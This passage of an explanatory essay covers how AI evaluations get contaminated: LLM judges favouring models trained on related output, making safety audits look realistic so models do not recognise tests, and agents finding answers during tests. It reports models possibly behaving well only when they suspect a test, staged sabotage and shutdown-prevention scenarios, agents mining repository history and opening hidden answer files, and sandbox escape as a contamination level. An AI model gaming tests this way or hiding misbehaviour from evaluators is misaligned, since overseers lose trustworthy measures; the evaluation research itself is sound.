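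They also scored the competition systems using the translations that each metric rated highest as references. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores and 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores. A system that translates better than a metric's underlying model may therefore get a lower score because its translations differ from that model's. But we would also expect a high correlation if the top-rated translations were simply good, and an earlier study of Prism-src found no evidence that this kind of similarity had distorted its rankings.

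Reference-free metrics are still useful, and some agree with human judgements better than reference-based ones do. Deutsch and colleagues recommend them for diagnosing problems but not for measuring progress. References seem to help most with individual passages, which is where a system chooses among candidates. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but standard reference-based metrics beat them on single segments.

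The same weakness exists outside translation. In one question-answering competition, entrants could compute the reference-free faithfulness score themselves. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* describes an entry that used seven language models to answer each question and another, GPT-4o-mini, to pick the answer most faithful to the supplied documents. GPT-4o-mini had also served as a judge in the benchmark's original paper. The entry came first of 26, with an overall score of 0.783. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen answers 0.98 for faithfulness, but they scored 0.93 in the organisers' evaluation.

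Part of the winning score came from the 97 unanswerable questions. They all came without documents, so a fixed reply that the system had no answer earned full marks on them. On the 285 fully answerable questions, choosing by faithfulness gave an overall score of 0.785, compared with 0.760 for choosing at random and 0.782 for the best single model.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the faithfulness score and two scores that use reference answers. Faithfulness rose from 0.922 to 0.998. That rise alone would have lifted the overall score to about 0.776, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the gain over random choice. The rest of the gain came from the scores that use references, so the chosen answers were probably somewhat better as well.

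## Why do LLM judges favour models trained on related models' output?

Developers often have a strong language model answer thousands of prompts, then train a cheaper model to imitate the answers. If they then use the strong model or a close relative as the judge, the cheaper model has already learned to write in a way that the judge tends to rate highly. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the problem after its cause, which is that the judge's preferences reach the cheaper model through its training data.

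A generator writes the training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge grades the student. Suppose the generator often starts with a one-line answer followed by a bulleted list, and the student learns to do the same. If the judge gives such answers extra credit regardless of their content, the student scores higher than an equally good model that writes in plain paragraphs, even though no test question or reference answer has leaked. Li and colleagues define preference leakage as a higher expected score for the student from a related judge than from an equally able unrelated one.

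The generator and judge may be related because they are the same model, or because developers fine-tuned one from the other or trained one on the other's output. They may also belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do, and so share much of their design and training data.

Self-preference is a different problem, in which a judge overrates its own answers. Evaluators can prevent it by never letting a model grade its own output. Preference leakage is harder to rule out, because the judge wrote none of the answers and developers often don't disclose whose output they trained on.

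### Measuring leakage with two judges

Li and colleagues compare two students, each trained on a different judge's output. Both judges compare the students' answers to the same questions. If WR(i, j) is student i's win rate according to judge j, and AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ · [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

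Here are some invented win rates.

| | Student A wins | Student B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 40% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% |

Each student's win rate averages 50% across the two judges but is 60% under its own judge, so both terms are 10/50 and the score is 20%. When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score is roughly the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 60 − 40 = 20 points.

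If student A is clearly better, and wins 80% of the time according to judge A and 60% according to judge B, the terms become 10/70 and 10/30. The score is 23.8%, which is barely different, because an advantage that both judges see mostly cancels out. But the score doesn't show how much of the bias comes from each judge. The results in the table could mean that the students are equally good and both judges are biased by 10 points, or that student A should win 60% of the time and only judge B is biased, by 20 points.

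### Which judges favoured their students?

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, producing three student models of each type. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included other models' output. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The researchers later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth judge. The table averages the results from the two benchmarks.

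| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern. When the researchers reworded the judges' instructions, one Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. Scores were usually higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, but Arena-Hard allows ties. If a tie counts as a win for neither student, win rates are lower, so the same shift in percentage points produces a higher score.

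Li and colleagues call preference leakage pervasive, but that is hard to reconcile with the last two rows, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no statistically significant leakage with either type of student. Evidently, training a model on a judge's output is not enough to make the judge favour that model.

A score near zero doesn't prove that the grades were fair, though. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences, each may overrate both students by the same amount, and these errors would cancel out in the score. Both students would then have an unfair lead over a third model trained on human-written text. Adding such a model to the comparison would show whether both students were overrated.

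The scores also suggest which judges are responsible. If every judge had a fixed bias towards its own students, the first three judges' scores for the Qwen students would imply a bias of about 24 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −2 for Llama. Three human annotators compared students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and relative to their verdicts the judges fell in the same order, with Gemini favouring its students most and Llama least. But the results with Claude don't fit a fixed bias. Gemini's pairing with Claude should have scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o's, and it scored only 3 points higher. The amount of leakage measured seems to depend on how the two judges' preferences differ.

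### What makes the leak larger or smaller

Li and colleagues varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
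| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. Nearly all of the bias remained after this extra step, even with prompts that the intermediate model had not trained on. The low figure for different series may partly reflect weaker judges, whose verdicts are probably noisier.

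Developers usually mix data from several sources, so the researchers also replaced part of the generator's text with human writing or with other models' output. The score rose as the generator's share of the mixture increased from 10% to 70%, and they found no threshold below which the leak disappeared.

The way the student learned mattered more. Imitating the generator's answers produced the 23.6% score. When the generator picked one answer from each pair and the student trained on those choices, the score was 5.2%. Giving the student four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt, without any training, produced −2.7%. Imitation may have taught the student more of what the judge favours than the explicit choices did because copying thousands of full answers also teaches layout and phrasing.

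Smaller students tended to show more leakage. Among the Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. The trend is modest and uneven, since the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest score among the Qwen 2.5 students (35.4%), not the two smaller ones. When test answers leak, however, larger models usually gain more. Li and colleagues suggest that small models can't memorise as much but easily pick up features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. Another possibility is that small students' answers differ less in substance, so more of the comparisons depend on style.

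### What do the judges respond to?

The judges don't seem to recognise their students' writing. When Li and colleagues tested them, they picked out their own student's answer from a pair between 30% and 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a small text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The students' writing therefore carries clear traces of its source, and a judge could reward those traces without being able to identify them.

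To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising format cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, style and format made a smaller difference and wording almost none. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, where a judge can check the answer, and higher on writing and programming.

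A more general explanation is that judges favour text that is familiar to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from its own model family. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since good answers may also be more predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a weaker link between self-preference and predictability, and stronger links with answer length and with a judge's ability to recognise its own writing.

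Model names can also influence grades. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers attached the names of four models to answers that all came from Claude Haiku 4.5. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 tended to favour answers labelled with their own company's models, though GPT-5.4 did so in only half of the comparisons. Hiding the names removes this bias but doesn't change the style of the answers.

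### Is the judge biased, or is the answer better?

An LLM judge that gives its own output high scores may be scoring it accurately. Most research on this question concerns self-preference, but the same doubt applies to the scores of student models (those trained on another model's output), because a student of a strong generator may really be better than its rivals.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual and programming questions whose answers can be checked. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, and the researchers looked at cases where exactly one was correct. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often,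 but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer.

Even that 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that has misunderstood a problem may pick the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B assigned an average probability of 62% to its own wrong answer being the better one, and about 43% when the wrong answer was another model's. Only the 19-point difference can count as self-preference.

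Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The remainder was not statistically significant in about half of the experiments. GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior news summaries over its own. But the control may remove too much. The researchers tested several models from each family, so some replacement answers probably came from models in the judge's own family. The control would subtract any favour the judge showed those models along with the effect of its uncertainty.

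Many tasks have no checkable answer, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three people rate each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and fitted a regression that can be simplified to

judge's score = judge's leniency + β · human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it).

With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and no leniency term, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. The measured effects were much smaller: GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by the equivalent of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also about the size of the gap between those two models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The same regression could estimate preference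 leakage if it included an extra term for answers by models trained on the judge's output.

If human raters miss a real difference in quality that the judge detects, the regression counts it as bias. Replacing people with a panel of unrelated judges is cheaper but can be unreliable for identifying bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that people agreed with such a panel on 80.2% of all comparisons, but on only 43.8% of those that the panel had classified as bias.

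### Do newer judges still favour their relatives?

Awuni and colleagues compared four model families in a design where no judge graded its own answers. They point out that people often mistake a judge's higher ratings of its own family for bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers far more support than it gave the others, but the other judges also rated Qwen highly. A fair test of bias compares how different judges rate the same answers.

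| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Qwen and Yi have the same advantage, 7.6 points, although a comparison within each judge's own verdicts had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral. Adding human verdicts didn't reduce the estimated family preference, but the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the answers. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which probably hides some of the preference.

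More recent models behave similarly. Pombal and colleagues asked judges to check answers against a list of specific criteria, which depends less on taste than choosing a favourite does. On a programming benchmark, judges had to predict whether a program would pass each hidden test. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but among tests that a program failed, it wrongly predicted a pass 20 times as often for its own programs as for unrelated models'. Some of this difference must come from shared misunderstanding, since a model that misreads a problem will write a faulty program and then overlook the fault. When the tests were sorted by difficulty into four groups, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of them, but sorting by average difficulty can't remove the effect of a blind spot specific to GPT-5.

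On HealthBench, which grades medical advice, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. The panel included another OpenAI model, so the real gap could be larger. But GPT-5 might have noticed merits that weaker judges missed. Llama judges showed no self-preference on HealthBench and the smallest family preference in Awuni and colleagues' study, which fits the low leakage scores for Llama 3.3.

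*GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as judges of AI agents. Relative to GPT-5.5, Opus favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on a 7-point scale. As with the preference leakage score, the gap could come from either judge. The two judges' rankings of the agents still had a correlation of 0.92. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, compared rankings of 11 models by a Gemini judge, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Even a correlation of 0.96 among 11 models allows four pairs of neighbours to swap places. Family preference is therefore unlikely to move a weak model to the top, but it can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

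Judges of images may be less affected. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found no favouritism among three judges that checked whether artificial rain, snow and similar effects looked real. Gemini accepted 65% of its own company's images with rain, compared with 87% for all judges together. The paper suggests that Gemini was unusually critical of its own company's images, but it seems to have been equally strict with everyone's, since its acceptance rate over all images was also about 20 points below the three judges' average.

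A model can also have an advantage as a judge when it wrote the test. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges by how well they compare conversations written by a language model. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. With the same change, Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges hardly moved. Not every model has this advantage. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which also tests evaluators, one model was 9.1 points more accurate on test pairs it had generated than on the rest, but another was 15.7 points less accurate.

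These newer studies test whether judges favour their own output and that of related models, but none trained a student model on a judge's output. They make preference leakage in current models more plausible without measuring it. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. This evidence from public leaderboards is also weak, because three models and a difference of about one place are too little to establish a cause.

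### Attempts to correct the grades

Li and colleagues tested several corrections on answers that people had already compared. Their measure, error bias, is how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than wrongly rejected it, so zero is ideal.

| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
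| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtracting an estimate from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last correction helped much, and it needs a separate set of similar comparisons to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing failed here even though rewriting had nearly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. How much of the 17.8 is preference leakage is also uncertain, because the paper describes the comparisons once as involving GPT-4's students and once as GPT-4 against its students, and the second would include self-preference. Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. Chen and colleagues likewise found that it reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it made some Qwen judges worse.

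Evaluators can instead choose unrelated judges. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models trained on larger ones' output, used three judges from neither the teacher's nor the student's family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving a model family for evaluation, but warns that some bias may remain because different families train on overlapping data.

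Choosing an unrelated judge also requires knowing which model's output the student was trained on. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to identify this teacher by comparing the student's answers with those of candidate models. In one test, the method identified the right teacher for three of four students. It can only choose among the candidates that the investigator includes.

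## Can examples of real use leak into the safety tests that are compared with them?

LLM judges also check how realistic safety tests are by comparing staged conversations with real ones. The judges are then scoring the program that writes the staged conversations, and its score may be too high if it has had special access to the real ones.

### Why safety tests need to look real

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Kissane and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a model fakes good behaviour whenever it suspects a test, so its auditors underestimate the danger.

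Models sometimes say they suspect a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) staged situations in which a model working as a research assistant could sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of them. The researchers found no sabotage, but they note that a model might attempt it only when confident that it wouldn't be caught.

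They also distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as tool output that looks fake, from suspicion caused by the task. More realistic tool output won't help if models rarely see that kind of task outside tests.

### How the realism win rate works

Many of these tests come from Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update with 70 new scenarios and new measures to stop models from recognising the tests. To run a Petri test, a researcher writes a short instruction, called the seed, and a language model called the auditor turns it into a conversation with another model, the target. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), plays the user and makes up the output of any tool the target calls. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can go back and try a different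 approach, creating a new branch. A third model then grades the target's behaviour.

In one of the seeds that Kissane and colleagues wrote, the user asks the target to fix a bug in a plotting library without changing the tests. One check in the library's test file will fail however the target changes the library's code. The auditor watches whether the target edits the check anyway.

To measure realism, an LLM judge ranks an audit transcript against a real one, knowing that one of the two comes from a test. After N such comparisons, each with a different real transcript,

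realism win rate = (number of real transcripts that the audit beats) / N.

An audit that beats 8 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 32%. If the judge could not distinguish audits from real transcripts, the win rate would be about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues preferred comparisons because ratings of single transcripts were unreliable, with Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelling real coding sessions as tests. The win rate is also flawed, because real conversations that involved harmful requests usually lost comparisons with other real conversations. A fair target for an audit is therefore the win rate of real conversations of the same kind, which may be below 50%.

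### Real material for the auditor

In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits with five seeds like the plotting one. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The references were 25 sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Standard Petri had a win rate of 4.6%. This rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to search and copy from. The judge also described the audits as "too clean" much less often. The target's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

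The folder helped less when the problem was the task itself. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, audits with the folder still won almost no comparisons. Rewriting the seed raised the win rate to 15.0%, and also adding the folder raised it to 19.3%.

The judge's choice also depends on the order of the transcripts. Menon found that Sonnet 4.5 gave audits a win rate 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second in the pair. For the stronger Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Even with the order balanced, Sonnet gave audits a win rate of 28% to 45%, although it rated every audit below every real conversation when it scored transcripts one at a time.

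Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 36% of pairs regardless of content and judges the other pairs correctly. If the order is balanced, audits would win 18% of comparisons through this bias alone. A bias of that size would account for roughly half of the win rates that Menon measured with Sonnet. The study was small (10 audits and 10 real conversations), and single ratings are not a gold standard either. But it suggests that the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, measured with the same judge throughout, is better evidence than the 32.8% level itself.

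### Did the auditor's material overlap with the references?

Kissane and colleagues filled the folder by hand. They don't report whether anything in it came from the 25 reference sessions.

Some overlap is harmless. According to the documentation page Petri's *Resources*, the folder that researchers can now download includes tool definitions from Claude Code, and the auditor is instructed to copy such material with little or no change. New Claude Code sessions would contain similar definitions, so a gain from copying them should carry over. An image generator that reproduces its training photographs has failed at its job, but an audit only has to be convincing, and copying real material helps make it convincing.

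Leakage would occur if the folder contained something specific to the reference sessions, such as notes on the first author's projects or examples of how that person writes to the assistant. Audits could then match those 25 sessions in ways that would not help when they are compared with other people's sessions. The win rate fell only slightly when the researchers made the codebases less relevant to the seeds, which suggests that the gain did not depend on a close match.

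In another experiment, the auditor did receive examples from the same source as the references. The audits tested whether the target would flatter users, and the folder contained real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations. These messages and the references came from the same part of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers don't say whether any conversation appeared in both sets. The win rate did not rise substantially, so any exposure had no clear effect.

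Souly and colleagues deliberately based their staged sessions on the references. They had a model summarise real Claude Code sessions, staged new sessions from the summaries and asked judges to tell the staged sessions from the real ones. This kept the tasks the same, so only the environment could reveal that a session was staged. The best judge was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. If the summaries carried over odd details from the real sessions, this result would overstate how realistic a staged session on a new task would be. The judges still recognised the sabotage tests, whose tasks had not come from real sessions.

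In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried an even closer match, beginning each audit with the exact first message of one of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Audits of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 won less than 20% of comparisons with the session that supplied the message, even with the better of the researchers' two methods. Against all 50 sessions, their best win rates were 33.1% and 29.0%, respectively.

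Sharing a reference's opening therefore seems to have made the comparison harder for the audits to win, probably because the judge could no longer mistake an odd but real task for a test. This differs from FID, which directly rewards resemblance to the references. Knowing which differences between audits and references the judge relies on would be more useful for raising a realism win rate, and a critic could pass on that knowledge.

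### A critic that never sees the references

The main method that Ahlqvist and colleagues propose, critique refinement, adds a critic to Petri. Before each of its turns, the auditor goes through these steps:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation, the draft and the seed, and suggests how to make the draft look more like real use.
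3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

The full version develops four drafts in parallel, rewrites each twice and then holds a knockout contest, at roughly 20 times the cost of a standard audit. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8, from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5 and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

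The references were 20 WildChat conversations from the earlier study and 20 Claude Code sessions drawn at random from about 3,000 that four people outside the project had donated. Neither the critic nor the model that chose between drafts saw any of the references, which rules out the most direct kind of leak.

A weaker form of leakage was still possible through the instructions for choosing between drafts. The researchers tried several wordings of these instructions and measured the win rate of each, partly against the same 20 WildChat conversations that they later used for scoring. The wording they kept could therefore suit those conversations unusually well. The effect is probably small, since the plain wording they chose did about as well as the best alternatives. They did not use the 20 donated Claude Code sessions in this step, so those sessions make a cleaner reference set.

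The judge was also a copy of the target, so the same model advised the auditor, chose the drafts and scored the result. This is the same metric interference that affects translations chosen by COMET. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rescore the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 rescore those of GPT-5.5, and the audits still beat the baseline. Swapping the judges tests whether the result depends on the judge's preferences, but not whether it depends on the references, which stayed the same.

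In coding audits, the researchers also ran the target inside real software such as Claude Code, which supplies its own system prompt and tool definitions. They removed this text before the judge read the transcripts, to test whether it alone explained the gain in the comparisons. The gain remained for most targets but disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What if the critic had seen them?

Suppose all 20 references come from one developer, who types in lower case and ends every session after about five messages, while the audits are in full sentences and run to 30 messages. A judge could use these differences to spot the audits without noticing anything unrealistic about them. Kissane and colleagues saw signs of this in a related test, where the judge had to find one audit among many real conversations and mentioned that it was much longer than the others.

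Now someone shows the references to the critic, which tells the auditor to write in lower case and stop after five messages. The judge can no longer use those two clues, so the win rate goes up. But other developers write long, careful messages. Against their sessions, the short audits do no better than before, because the made-up tool output still reveals that they are audits.

A second reference set that the critic has never seen would reveal the problem. The figures below are invented.

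| Audits | References the critic saw | Unseen references |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 10% | 12% |
| With a critic that learned only the developer's habits | 30% | 12% |
| With a critic that made the audits more realistic | 30% | 32% |
| With a critic that did some of both | 30% | 20% |

The leak is the gain on the references the critic saw minus the gain on the unseen ones. In the last row, that is 20 − 8 = 12 points. The calculation uses gains rather than final win rates because one set may be harder to beat than the other.

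The unseen sessions also have to come from other developers. More sessions by the same developer would share the same habits, and the leak would look like a real improvement. Evaluators should put all of a developer's sessions in the same set. The second set stops being unseen once someone uses it to choose between versions of the critic.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simpler alternative to their critic. They let the auditor produce several branches per audit and kept the most realistic one. In one calculation, they used the same 20 references to pick the branch and to score it. In the other, they used half of the references to pick the branch and the other half to score it, then averaged the results over every balanced split.

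| Target | Standard audit | Best branch, scored on the references that picked it | Best branch, scored on held-out references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

On held-out references, about half of the apparent gain over a standard audit disappeared for Sonnet 4.6, and all of it disappeared for Opus 4.8. No auditor or critic had read a reference, so using the references to pick the winning branch was enough to inflate the score. The held-out figures may be slightly too low, because choosing a branch with half as many references was less reliable. Critique refinement reached 27.8% for Sonnet 4.6 without using the references to choose anything.

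### Audits that start from real sessions

Audits can also include real sessions, which must then be kept separate from the references. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had an auditor continue it. They wanted to see whether models would go beyond what the user had asked, for example by unlocking a protected file.

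The researchers set aside the reference sessions before choosing the sessions from which they built the audits, so no audit was compared with its own source. Ten of the 30 references contained real misbehaviour so that the judge could not recognise an audit by misbehaviour alone. The audits had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the complete real sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits that Petri generated from scratch.

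The 0.42 is weak evidence of the continuation's quality, because the judge also read the real opening and the auditor added at most three exchanges. Differences between the source sessions explained 92% of the variation in win rates. But the target reads the real opening too, so the realism is not an artefact of the scoring. The target raised the possibility of being in a test in only 5 of 900 audits, and never stated outright that it was in one.

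Separate sessions can still come from the same project. One repository supplies almost a third of the eligible sessions in SWE-Chat. Lim and Neo used at most four sessions from any repository for their audits, but they don't describe a similar limit for the references or a rule against using one repository for both audits and references. Shared projects shouldn't affect the comparison between 0.42 and 0.43, because each audit and its source session share a repository. The lead over Petri's audits is less certain, because those audits had no real project in common with the references. Repeating the comparison with references from other repositories would show whether the lead depends on shared projects.

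## What happens when a system finds the answers during the test?

In the realism studies, researchers chose which real sessions the auditor could read, but an AI agent with a web browser or a command line can come across test material that nobody meant it to have. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination, the last of the five types in their classification, and divide it into three levels according to where the answer is.

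| Level | Where the answer is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | In the files that the agent works with | A copy of a program's code includes the later repair of the bug |
| Retrieval | On the open web | A website hosts the benchmark together with its answers |
| Adversarial | Behind a barrier meant to isolate the agent | An agent breaks out of the sealed-off computer that runs the test |

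Writing a test after a model's training data ended doesn't prevent a system from finding the answers during the test. Suppose the training data end in January, and someone writes a question in March and posts it with its answer in April. The model can't have memorised the answer, but an agent that uses the model in May can find it.

Benchmark designers can't rule out acquired contamination in advance, because it depends on which agent takes the test, which tools it has, and what those tools can reach that day. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents, which search the web repeatedly before answering, on the same 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of the questions, Step Deep Research for 9% and Valyu for none. But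 Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so even frequent leaks could raise its score only slightly.

### Answers left in the test environment

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source programs. An agent receives the code as it was before the developers fixed the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. The code comes from repositories that record every change, so a careless copy can include the developers' fix. Users of one version, SWE-bench Verified, found agents searching this history for later changes, according to *Background*, part of a 2025 review by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

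A system that searches the history doesn't always find the fix. When CAISI checked its own logs, it found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later changes, including one to the tests for the bug it was working on. No model had viewed the fix itself.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a more serious case on a related benchmark. Zheng and colleagues found that some models went almost straight to the change containing the fix and hardly explored the code. The agents could also access answer files and hidden test material, and the researchers confirmed such cases on 103 tasks for one model, GLM-5.2.

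Such leaks are easy to create by accident. CAISI left an answer in a configuration file for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and noticed only when agents found it.

### Answers found on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity. They flagged a question whenever an agent retrieved what looked like a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. This happened on about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, and on 1.0% to 4.2% of the questions in two other benchmarks. Access to the official copy of Humanity's Last Exam is restricted, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies.

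On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest. In one case, it replaced its own answer with the one it had found. To check whether the flagged questions were easier, the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

If 3.4% of the questions leaked, and leakage made each of them 15 percentage points more likely to be answered correctly, the overall score rose by 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. Han and colleagues warn that small differences can decide which system leads a difficult benchmark, but half a point would not have reversed the order in their example, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points.

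This estimate misses copies on sites other than Hugging Face and depends on a crude filter. For Humanity's Last Exam, the filter flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which would include a dataset with "athletes" in its name. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, fell further below normal. Newer pages therefore seem to have helped, but some of them may have been legitimate sources. Date limits can also let newer material through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that search engines' date filters are not enough for a credible test on past events.

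Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six medical benchmarks and examined the pages it found. They separated three kinds of exposure: search results from sites that host benchmarks, pages containing a question without its answer, and pages containing both. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. On two of the six benchmarks, it did worse on questions where benchmark sites had appeared in its search results, so counting suspicious web addresses is a poor way to measure score inflation.

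The biggest leak was on MedMCQA, where the agent found pages containing the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. It had the right provisional answer 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% of the time one turn later. The 19% figure is artificially low because the researchers counted turns without a provisional answer as wrong.

The effect on the final MedMCQA score was much smaller. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. Without web search, it scored 72% on the whole test. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, finding their answers added between 2.4 and 5.4 points to its overall score of 87%. The lower figure assumes that the agent would otherwise have found other useful pages, and the higher one assumes that it would have found nothing.

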